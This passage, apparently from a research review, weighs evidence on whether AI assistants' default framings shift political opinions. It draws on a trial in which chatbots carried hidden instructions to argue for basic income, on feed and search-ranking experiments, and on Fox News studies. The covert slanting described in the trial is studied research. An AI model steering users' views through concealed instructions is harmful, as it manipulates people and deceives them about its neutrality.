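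The chatbot also moved opponents further towards basic income (0.057 SD) than it moved supporters away from it (0.022 SD). The open conversation moved supporters nearly twice as far as it moved opponents, so stubbornness among supporters does not explain the difference. The models worked in a case for basic income more easily than a case against it, and when they argued against it they often conceded its benefits first. The difference could be chance, but it fits the earlier trial in which GPT-4o was better at defending feminism than at criticising it. A hidden instruction adds to a model's existing lean or works against it, but this trial could not measure the effect of the lean itself because the control group was exposed to it too.

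Repetition is the main reason to think that defaults might matter more than single conversations, and the trial hardly tested it. Over eight weeks, people whose chatbot had the hidden instruction saw basic income mentioned in about two conversations on average. Most saw only a couple of remarks about it or none at all. Many first saw it mentioned in the last three weeks, after the researchers had added the news stories and suggested topics.

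A default framing can also slant an assistant's answers on many subjects at once. Suppose an assistant moved each of 20 political opinions 0.034 SD to the left. People who are left-wing on one subject are often not on another, so an average over the 20 opinions varies less from person to person than a single opinion does. If the typical correlation between opinions were 0.2, the average would have about half the SD of a single opinion, and the same shifts would move people's overall political leaning by about 0.07 SD. A trial that measured only one opinion would understate this effect by about half. Velez and colleagues rightly point out that slant on many subjects would also give auditors more chances to find it.

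The trial also did not show whether the effect lasts. The researchers had registered a second survey for four weeks after the first, but they cancelled it because the initial effect was only 0.034 SD. Cancelling was a reasonable way to save money, since whatever remained of the effect would have been almost impossible to measure. Without that survey, the best evidence on durability comes from the unregistered pilot.

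The study also could not measure spillovers. The 3,160 participants were scattered over three states, so people with the hidden instruction seldom knew anyone in the comparison groups, which protects the comparison from contamination. But the researchers did not survey participants' friends or families, so the estimate omits any effect on people who heard participants repeat the chatbot's remarks.

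The sample is also a reason not to apply the result too widely. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters the researchers emailed entered the experiment. About 51% of participants were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% on the voter rolls. Participants had also voted more often, so they may have had firmer opinions than most people. Random assignment makes the comparison valid for these volunteers, but it doesn't make them similar to the people who didn't take part.

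### Growing used to an assistant

Long use could also change how people treat an assistant's answers, whatever those answers contain. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. For some, the model remembered earlier conversations. For others, it had a summary of a long questionnaire about them, and for the rest it had no personal information. In all three groups, as the days went on, people found the model more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of this, and at first it made people less willing to follow the advice.

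After five days, participants without a personalised model and those whose model remembered their conversations also reported being less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. If something similar happened with political questions, an assistant would gain influence because its users would both trust it more and check its answers with fewer people. But relationship advice is very different from political questions such as abortion law, and Akbulut and colleagues did not measure political beliefs. Everyone in their experiment used a model, so there was no comparison group for the changes common to all groups. Those changes may partly reflect the effect of answering the same questionnaire day after day, or the loss of the tenth of participants who dropped out.

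The basic income trial offers a weak test of whether trust makes people easier to influence. Views shifted by 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the chatbot before the hidden instruction began, and by 0.021 SD among those who had not. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

A better test of defaults would give people two versions of an assistant that differ only in their default answers, let them ask whatever they like, and measure many opinions. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes such an experiment. For six months, one group would use an assistant with its default settings, and a second would use the same model instructed to present several perspectives and flag uncertainty. A third group would carry on without the assistant. The researchers would track participants' opinions on eight to ten policies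 and their hostility towards the other party.

According to the proposal, some people would hardly use the assistant they were given, and some in the third group would use a rival product. Both would push the measured differences towards zero. The planned 600 to 900 participants are also too few. Even if the measurements were as precise as those in the basic income trial, 300 people per group would leave a margin of error of about 0.07 SD, twice the effect Velez and colleagues found.

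## Experiments on social media feeds and search rankings

Social media feeds are the closest earlier example of a default that a company sets and millions of people use. An algorithm selects and orders the posts people see, and most users don't change the setting. Researchers have randomly assigned real users to different feeds for weeks at a time, and the results depend heavily on which feed people used before the experiment.

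### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The default feed was algorithmic: it reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because anyone could switch feeds, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) without X's cooperation.

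The researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they were using. About 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. They then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to use it for about seven weeks and come back for a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

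The study is in effect two experiments. One tests the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other tests the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of attitudes to policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). That is close to Coppock's figure for an opinion piece, but it came from weeks of ordinary browsing. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found that using a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up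 or down people's X feeds did change their hostility towards the other party.

The asymmetry needs its own test, because two effects can be the same size even if only one is statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues include such a test in their supplementary material, and the main estimates allow a rough version. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The second experiment had three times as many people as the first, so a small sample doesn't explain its non-significant result.

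The raw averages for the four groups show the pattern more clearly.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Shares Republican policy priorities | Thinks the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
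| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed stand out from the other groups. After seven weeks, those who had switched to the algorithm looked much like those who had used it all along. This would be expected if the algorithm had already changed the views of its long-standing users and the change lasted after it was turned off. But random assignment makes only the first two rows comparable with each other, and the last two with each other.

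The "on" result comes entirely from the quarter of users who had left the default. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to match the two groups on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The experiment therefore can't directly show how the algorithm had affected the 76% who kept the default, the group that matters most when judging a default.

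The study may not show the effect of a first exposure either. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, most people on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If the algorithm's effects lasted for years, some of these people's views should already have shifted, and switching back should have had less effect. Perhaps their earlier exposure was short, or the algorithm had changed since. Celia Díaz Catalán, an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also points out that the study can't show how the algorithm would affect someone new to X.

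About 21% of American adults use X, so if all of them reacted like the people who switched the algorithm on, the national average would move by only about 0.025 SD, not counting any influence through the journalists and politicians who use the site. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties on policy even though it did not change party loyalties.

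### Accounts that people keep following

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. The algorithmic feed leaned right compared with the chronological one, although both had about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The feeds differed more in who was posting. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, where political activists were more prominent.

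People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists (by 0.18 SD), whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feed. If they had turned the algorithm off after seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their feed would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off would therefore have left much of that material in place. People who did turn it off made no detectable change to the kinds of accounts they followed.

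This explanation of the asymmetry is plausible, but the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again. They also didn't know which accounts the long-standing users had originally found through the algorithm. Opinions could also persist without the feed, since someone who has come to distrust Zelensky can go on distrusting him without seeing more posts about him. Under either explanation, removing the algorithm for seven weeks would show little effect on opinions.

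### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Earlier experiments had tested only what happens when an algorithm is removed. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the presidential election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes, polarisation or knowledge.

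The academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings.

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of internal documents, objected to the timing, arguing that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would fill their feeds (Stars and Stripes, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues later found a similar mechanism on X, and they suggest that it helps explain Meta's null result. They cite two experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether, losing both the algorithm and the accounts they followed. One, in 2018, reduced political polarisation. The other, in 2020, seemed to reduce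 support for Donald Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. This evidence is indirect, because leaving Facebook also frees time and removes contact with friends.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later disputed the comparison group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. People in the comparison group used that algorithm, so their feed changed partway through the experiment. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until March.

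If the emergency changes caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm's share of untrustworthy content would have been roughly 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78), instead of 41% lower. That probably overstates the problem, because election day came almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and the public doesn't know when Meta made most of the changes.

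The criticism limits the null result to a comparison between a chronological feed and an algorithm that was, for part of the time, unusually strict about misinformation. It doesn't show that the algorithm changed anyone's beliefs. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. An experiment on an assistant could have the same problem if the company updated the comparison group's model halfway through, so researchers should save the answers that both groups receive.

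### Search rankings

Search rankings resemble an assistant's defaults more than feeds do, because people consult a search engine with a question in mind. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read short introductions to the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine, and then chose again. The researchers varied the order of the results so that pages favouring one candidate came first. In the first two studies, Americans chose between two Australian politicians they hardly knew. The third study took place in India just before a real election.

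Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by up to 80% in some groups. Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that these figures greatly exaggerate the effect. In one of Epstein and Robertson's experiments, a ranking that favoured candidate A raised her support from 8 to 22 people in a group of 34, and a ranking that favoured candidate B raised his from 23 to 24 in another group of 34. Their measure, "vote manipulation power", is the combined gain divided by the combined number of initial supporters, or 15 ÷ 31 = 48%. As a share of all 68 people in the two groups, the gain was 22 percentage points, and nearly all of it went to candidate A.

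In India, the favoured candidates gained 77 supporters among 2,150 participants, or 3.6 percentage points. On Epstein and Robertson's measure, this gain is 10.6%. According to Zweig, the two researchers reached 20% only by leaving out people who had abandoned the favoured candidate, and 80% by selecting one demographic group among many. An effect of three or four points on voters who know the candidates could still decide a close election, but the study measured it immediately after a single search.

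Epstein and his colleagues have repeated the result several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in an earlier experiment. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%.

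Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested three subjects other than elections. On one of them, whether AI is useful or dangerous, the number of people who chose the view that the search results favoured rose from 124 to 155 out of 246. They report this as a 25% increase, but the share of participants who chose that view rose by 12.6 percentage points. They had excluded anyone with strong beliefs about AI. Two of the three experiments used participants recruited in 2016.

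These replications share an author and a measure, and they all asked for opinions straight after the search. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent, preregistered test of whether the order of results causes the effect. Across five debated topics, people with mild opinions changed their minds by similar amounts whether the ranking was biased or not. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view dominated the pages they had looked at. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Epstein and Li's participants had five pages of results and could easily stop after the first, in which case the ranking would largely determine what they read.

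In one experiment in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein's measure rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three, so the second and third searches together added less than the first. If assistants work similarly, the earliest answers on a subject would matter most, and a study that began after people had read those answers would miss much of the effect.

### Forming the comparison group before exposure

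Suppose an assistant's default moves new users by 3 points on a 100-point abortion scale during their first year and has no further effect. The company then gives a randomly chosen half of its long-standing users a neutral default for seven weeks. If opinions last, the two halves will give the same answers, and the company could report that its default has no influence. If it had instead given half of its new users the neutral default from their first day, it would have found the 3-point shift.

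The longer an effect lasts after exposure ends, the more a removal test misleads. An assistant has no list of followed accounts, but its memory of past conversations, or a news source a user found through it, might play a similar role. In the pilot for the eight-week assistant experiment, opinions drifted back over about nine weeks after the slanted instructions ended. A removal test could detect an effect that fades like that if it ran for months.

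Hundreds of millions of people already use AI assistants, so people who have never tried one are hard to find and probably unusual. A company could instead study its existing users on a new subject, such as a ballot measure that has just been announced. Nobody would have asked an assistant about the measure before, so the company could randomly divide users into two groups and give each a different default answer from the first question onwards. It could also keep the old default for a random group of users whenever it changes one. Neither design would measure how years of earlier answers had already affected users' general outlook.

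### Where the comparison with feeds breaks down

A feed selects posts that other people wrote, whereas an assistant writes the answer itself. Users of X can see that a post comes from an activist and then discount the post, or block or follow the account. An assistant can combine an activist's argument and a newspaper's facts in one paragraph, in the same even tone. The feed experiments therefore provide evidence about the effects of selecting material, but little about the effects of wording, such as calling a law a "heartbeat" law or a "six-week ban".

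An assistant also has no equivalent of the chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often but gives researchers a simple comparison that involves no judgement about content. An assistant has to describe the law somehow, so researchers can only compare one wording with another.

About half of the posts in the X experiment were political, and people saw them whether or not they had asked to. Conversations with assistants are political much less often, but when they are, the user has usually raised the subject. The 0.12 SD effect found on X could therefore be larger or smaller than an assistant's effect.

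A featured snippet, a short extract from a web page that appears above the other search results, is closer to an assistant's answer than a list of links is. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to adopt the snippet's position on subjects such as school uniforms, and that they used its reasoning when they explained their own views. A study of assistants should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their opinions.

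## Natural experiments with partisan television

The experiments on assistants and feeds followed volunteers for a few months at most. Economists studying Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, have followed whole towns and counties for up to two decades without randomising anyone. They could do this because some places got Fox News earlier, or on a more convenient channel number, for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

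### How Fox News spread

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Only cable and satellite carried it, so the channel needed contracts with cable companies. Most towns had a single cable company with limited channel space, and adding Fox News often meant dropping another channel. Whether a town got Fox News depended largely on when its cable company signed. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought one of the first companies to sign, carried Fox News in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

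In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. About 20% of the towns had Fox News on cable by the November 2000 election. DellaVigna and Kaplan used difference-in-differences to test whether the Republican share of the presidential vote rose more between 1996 and 2000 in towns that had gained the channel than in the others.

Before adjusting for differences between towns, it rose less in towns with Fox News (5.9 percentage points) than in towns without the channel (7.1 points). But the towns with Fox News were larger and more urban, and their cable systems carried many more channels, so their votes might have moved differently even without Fox News. The table shows how the estimate changed as the researchers adjusted for such differences, with each town weighted by its number of votes.

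| What the comparison allows for | Effect on Republican vote share, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.98 to 0.48 |
| Demographics | 0.27 | −0.20 to 0.74 |
| Demographics and cable system | 0.80 | 0.29 to 1.31 |
| The same, within congressional districts | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.72 |
| The same, within counties | 0.69 | 0.41 to 0.97 |

The last two rows are the main estimates. Applied to the whole country, they imply that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes, including an estimated 10,757 in Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes.

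Because the estimate changes sign depending on the adjustments, DellaVigna and Kaplan tested whether those adjustments were adequate. Among otherwise similar towns in the same district, the 1996 vote did not predict which ones would have Fox News by 2000. Towns that got the channel only between 2000 and 2003 showed no extra shift to the Republicans before it arrived (an estimate of −0.01 points, give or take 0.24). If Fox News had been expanding into places already turning conservative, these towns should have shown such a shift.

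Another test found no "effect" of Fox News on elections held before the channel existed. But the test could have missed an earlier trend as large as the estimated Fox News effect, because data for those years covered fewer than half of the towns and the margins of error were 0.5 to 0.6 points.

### A null result and some misclassified towns

DellaVigna and Kaplan's first draft found no effect. It gave a village the same weight as a city, covered 24 states instead of 28, and included several hundred towns with unreliable data. The published paper changed all three and shows how each change affected the estimate. The reasons for the changes are good. For example, a study of how the average voter responded should weight towns by their number of voters. Still, researchers who revise an analysis after a null result have more chances to find an effect, so confirmation from different data matters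 more than usual.

Ten years later, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, checked DellaVigna and Kaplan's classification of towns against records from the ratings company Nielsen. Nearly 40% of the towns classified as lacking Fox News on cable did have it. With the corrected data, the estimated effect was 0.26 to 0.36 points instead of 0.4 to 0.7.

Random mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller, because they mix exposed towns into the comparison group. Correcting them should therefore have raised the estimate. Instead, an effect remained but fell to about half its published size, which suggests that the mistakes were not random or that the original figure was partly due to chance.

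### The persuasion rate

A change in a town's vote doesn't show how persuasive a channel is, because most residents may never watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate, which is the share of exposed people not already convinced whom a message convinces:

persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure ÷ share not already convinced

The outcome here is the share of all adults who vote Republican. In the comparison within districts, the 0.42-point rise in the vote share corresponds to about 0.32% of adults, once one allows for people who don't vote. Having Fox News on cable raised the share of adults who watched it by an estimated 12.7 percentage points. About a quarter of adults voted Republican, which leaves 74.6% to convince. The persuasion rate is then

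0.0032 ÷ 0.127 ÷ 0.746 ≈ 0.034,

so Fox News convinced about 3.4% of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. The paper reports three other versions of this figure.

| Towns compared within | Who counts as a viewer | Extra adults voting Republican | Extra viewers | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | 0.32% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
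| Counties | Anyone who recalls watching in the past week | 0.53% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Districts | People whose diary shows a full half-hour | 0.32% | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Counties | People whose diary shows a full half-hour | 0.53% | 2.5% | 28.3% |

The abstract of DellaVigna and Kaplan's 2006 working paper gave a persuasion rate of 3 to 8%, while the published abstract gave 3 to 28%. Both gave the same estimated effect on votes, 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The published range is wider because it adds a stricter definition of a viewer, which divides the same number of extra votes among fewer people and makes each viewer appear easier to persuade. The working paper's introduction had already given rates of up to 30% for other audience measures, but its abstract left them out.

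Neither definition is clearly right. The diary measure leaves out people who watch for 20 minutes every evening, and the recall measure includes people who misremember or saw the channel only for a moment. The recall figures are also partly estimated, because the researchers had only diary data for most of the towns they needed and multiplied it by 3.43, the ratio between the two measures for CNN. Using Fox News's own ratio, about 4.7, would have lowered the range from 3–8% to about 2–6%.

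A study of assistants would also have to choose whom to count as exposed. It could count everyone who asked a political question in the past month, or only those who had a long conversation about the subject. The persuasion rate could differ severalfold depending on that choice, even if the effect on the country were the same.

### Whose minds the rate describes

The formula has a subtler fault, which *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) illustrates with votes for Silvio Berlusconi's coalition in Italy. People just past a threshold were 60 percentage points more likely to receive the persuasive information, and 5.6 points less likely to vote for the coalition. Of those just short of the threshold, 54% voted for it, so the usual formula gives

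0.056 ÷ 0.6 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.17.

The 17% is not a valid persuasion rate for any particular group, because its calculation mixes two groups. The first division gives the effect on compliers, the people whose exposure depended on the threshold, but the 54% describes everyone near the threshold. If 70% of the compliers would have voted for Berlusconi's coalition, their true persuasion rate is 13%, and if 40% would have, it is 23%.

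The Fox News figures have the same weakness. DellaVigna and Kaplan assumed that Republicans were no more likely than others to watch, because their audience data came from after the channel's arrival and could not separate viewers who were already Republican from viewers the channel had converted. If Republicans were more likely to watch, fewer viewers were left to convince, so the true persuasion rate is higher than the table shows.

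Russia is another foreign case, besides Berlusconi's Italy. Martin and Yurukoglu cite research on its 1999 election, in which watching an independent news channel increased the vote for opposition parties and reduced turnout.

### Channel numbers as a source of chance

By 2004 almost every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead used its position in the channel lineup. Someone flicking upwards from a popular low-numbered channel is more likely to reach position 25 than position 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number and left them there to avoid confusing customers, so Fox News's position depended largely on when each company had added it.

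Economists call a variable like channel position an instrument because it changes how much people watch but should have no other connection with how they vote. Moving Fox News up the channel list by one standard deviation, or about 17 places, raised average viewing by about 2.5 minutes a week, which raised the Republican share of the 2008 presidential vote by 0.3 points. The 2.5 minutes is an average over all households, including those without cable, so presumably a few people watched much more and most watched no more than before.

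The best check on this design uses satellite subscribers, who all saw the same national list of channels. If cable companies had put Fox News in better positions where people already liked it, satellite subscribers in those areas should also have watched more of it. There was no detectable sign of this, and the local cable position was about five times as strongly related to cable subscribers' viewing as to satellite subscribers'. Fox News also did not have better positions in areas that had voted more heavily Republican in 1996.

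The effect on votes is less certain than the effect on viewing. The 95% interval for the 0.3-point estimate runs from just above zero to about 0.6. When Martin and Yurukoglu compared only places in the same county, the estimate was similar but the interval included zero. They found no clear effect for MSNBC, a rival channel that turned liberal around 2006. But MSNBC had far fewer viewers, so this does not show that liberal slant persuades less.

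Their most striking number comes from a simulation in which cable systems had never carried Fox News. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. Average Fox News viewing across the areas in their 2008 data was about 49 minutes a week. The 2008 estimate is roughly what one gets by assuming that each of those minutes affected votes as much as each of the 2.5 minutes by which channel numbers changed viewing. That assumption is unlikely to hold. People who watch Fox News because its channel number is convenient are casual viewers and may be open to persuasion, while those who would look for it on any channel mostly agree with it already.

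The model allows for some of this, but it also assumes that slanted news never pushes viewers in the opposite direction. Its persuasion rate for 2000 is 58%, twice the upper end of DellaVigna and Kaplan's range for the same channel and election. The 0.3-point figure is based much more directly on what the researchers observed.

### Twenty years of effects

A change in votes does not necessarily reflect a change in beliefs. Fox News also seemed to raise turnout in 2000, especially in Democratic districts, and DellaVigna and Kaplan suspect that it mainly brought out people there who would not otherwise have voted. Some of them may already have been conservatives. If so, the channel changed the result without changing many people's beliefs, much as the petition chatbots mostly collected signatures from people who already agreed.

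*From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by combining surveys of about 661,000 Americans with election results from 2000 to 2020, again using channel positions. According to *The impact of Fox News on American democracy* (2025), a blog post that quotes the article at length, a channel position one standard deviation (SD) better raised the share of people identifying as Republican by about one percentage point. It also moved the average American's policy views 0.03 to 0.04 SD to the right in recent years, so the channel had changed more than turnout.

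Fox News's effect on the Republican presidential vote was minimal in 2000 and 2004 and about 0.3 points in 2008. Dolan (2025), in *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, estimates it at 0.5 to 0.6 points in recent elections. Republicans running for the Senate, the House and governorships gained similar or somewhat larger amounts. Fox News covers few of those races in any detail, so it probably shifted people's general outlook rather than their opinion of particular candidates. DellaVigna and Kaplan drew the same conclusion from the 2000 Senate races.

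The shift in policy views is about the same size as the 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of a chatbot's hidden arguments about basic income, but everyone in that trial's treatment group used the chatbot with the hidden instruction. The Fox News figure is an average over whole populations, including people who never watch the channel, and it comes from only 22 extra minutes of viewing per month.

The effect could have grown for any of three reasons, and the data can't separate them. One is that exposure accumulates. Channel positions hardly changed, so by 2016 people in places where Fox News had a favorable channel number had been watching more of it for well over a decade. The other two are that the channel's audience roughly doubled between 2000 and 2008 and that its language moved to the right.

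The ideology result is also less settled than the voting result. An earlier version, *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (2021), reported a shift of about 0.01 SD, at most a third of the later figure. The vote estimates changed much less between the two versions.

Ash and colleagues had audience figures for only four years, so they mostly related votes directly to channel positions. If channel positions are as good as random, this gives a causal estimate, the intention-to-treat effect, but not the effect per viewer. The blog post concludes that a causal effect needs more evidence because they never estimated the effect of viewing itself, but this seems too strict.

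Dolan's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect per weekly minute of viewing. Twenty-two minutes a month is about five minutes a week, so 0.5 to 0.6 points works out to 0.10 to 0.12 points per weekly minute. Martin and Yurukoglu's result also works out to 0.12. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but both studies used channel positions as an instrument, so a hidden flaw in that instrument would affect both results.

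### Effects on people who don't watch

Comparisons between places have an advantage over the experiments with individuals because they include people who never watched Fox News but heard its arguments from a neighbour. They can also include effects through other media. *Media Slant is Contagious*, by Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, reports that the channel influenced the slant of local newspapers between 1995 and 2008.

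Spillovers can also inflate the persuasion rate. If some of the extra Republican votes came from newspaper readers who never saw the channel, dividing all of those votes by the number of viewers overstates how persuasive the channel was.

Other effects spread between places. *A New Sheriff in Town*, a book chapter on the spread of Fox News, describes how the channel influenced elected politicians as well as viewers. When a senator changes position because of Fox News, the change affects every town in the state, including those without the channel. Comparing towns cancels out any effect they share, so even a sound design can understate the effect on the whole population.

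### Working backwards for an assistant

The formula also runs in reverse. Suppose that an assistant's default framing favours one side of a referendum, and that 10% of adults read its answers on the subject. Half of them do not already support that side, and the persuasion rate is 5%, near the middle of DellaVigna and Kaplan's recall-based range. The share of adults who support the measure then rises by

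0.05 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or a quarter of a percentage point. In a country with 200 million adults that is 500,000 people, enough to decide a close vote but far too few for anybody to notice in an opinion poll.

A natural experiment might also miss an effect of a quarter of a percentage point. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate within districts had a margin of error of 0.3 points, even with 9,256 towns. A study that precise would have less than an even chance of detecting the effect, so a null result could mean either that there was no effect or that half a million people had changed their minds.

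The 5% rate comes from television and could be too high for assistants, because Fox News viewers could watch for years before they voted, whereas someone might read a single answer about a referendum. It could also be too low, because that person asked the question and may not suspect a slant. A rate of 3% gives a result of 0.15 points, and 28% gives 1.4 points. But the 28% applies only to people who watched for at least half an hour at a time, so it should not be applied to everyone who read one paragraph from an assistant.

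### What television offered researchers

Cable companies brought Fox News to some towns years before others. An AI company usually releases an assistant to a whole country at once, and an assistant has no equivalent of a channel number. Researchers have to look for exceptions, such as national bans.

Fox News also had a slant that outsiders could measure. Martin and Yurukoglu used transcripts to compare its vocabulary with that of members of Congress, for example whether a programme used "war in Iraq" or "global war on terror". The slant changed over the years, but every viewer of a programme heard the same words, and the transcripts remain available. An assistant's slant is harder to measure because its conversations are private and its answers can change overnight, as Grok's answers on abortion did between two versions.

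Viewers could also recognise the slant, and might have discounted it. DellaVigna and Kaplan reasoned that if people were only gradually learning how biased the channel was, its effect should have faded after 2000. Instead, the Republican vote rose by a further 0.2 points by 2004 in the towns that already had the channel. That rise could be due to chance, and the audience was growing, so it is weak evidence that a familiar slant keeps persuading people. It provides no evidence about a slant that users don't recognise.

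Television audiences were also easier to tell apart than the users of AI assistants. Ratings showed who watched Fox News and who watched CNN, and researchers could use satellite subscribers as a comparison group. The same assistant serves conservatives and liberals, and its effects on the two groups could cancel out in a town's vote.

Finally, officials count votes by place, so economists had the same outcome measure for thousands of towns at no cost. Nobody records beliefs about abortion law town by town, and surveys rarely include enough people from one town to estimate them. Researchers could still use election results, but presidential elections are four years apart, and a company may replace its model several times in between.

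## What studies of state censorship show

People in China have much less choice of media than Fox News viewers, because their government controls the domestic press, writes the school politics textbooks and blocks many foreign websites. These controls are among the strongest defaults anyone has imposed on a whole population. But cheap software can bypass the website blocks, so researchers can also test whether people leave a default when an alternative is available.

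### Free access that few students used

China's system for blocking foreign websites is known as the Great Firewall. In 2015 it blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Software for getting around it cost at most $25 a month and no law explicitly regulated its use, but only about 3% of China's internet users regularly paid for it. To find out whether cost was the obstacle, Chen and Yang (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019) gave the software to university students in Beijing and followed them for 18 months.

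Accounts of this experiment give its size as either 1,800 or 1,400 students. Chen and Yang recruited 1,807, but 331 of them already used such software, so the researchers only observed those students and randomly assigned the other 1,476. The figure of 1,400 comes from the 1,372 students who completed the final survey. That number includes some of the 331, so the comparison between randomised groups probably includes about 1,100 people. Drop-out rates did not differ detectably between the groups.

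| Group | Students assigned | Free software | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that described blocked news sites and pointed out that these often reported sensitive events differently. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 on each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. The encouragement-only group got the same newsletters and quizzes but could not open the site. Including this group let the researchers separate the effect of the news on students' views from the effect of their own apparent endorsement of it. The encouragement-only and control groups were almost identical in the end,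 so the endorsement alone seems to have had no effect.

Only 55% of the access-only group activated the software. The group had presumably seen the offer, because 86% of students who won a subscription to a Chinese video service, announced the same way, activated it within a week. Active users in the access-only group spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly on sites such as Google, YouTube and social networks. Fewer than 5% of them regularly visited a foreign news site.

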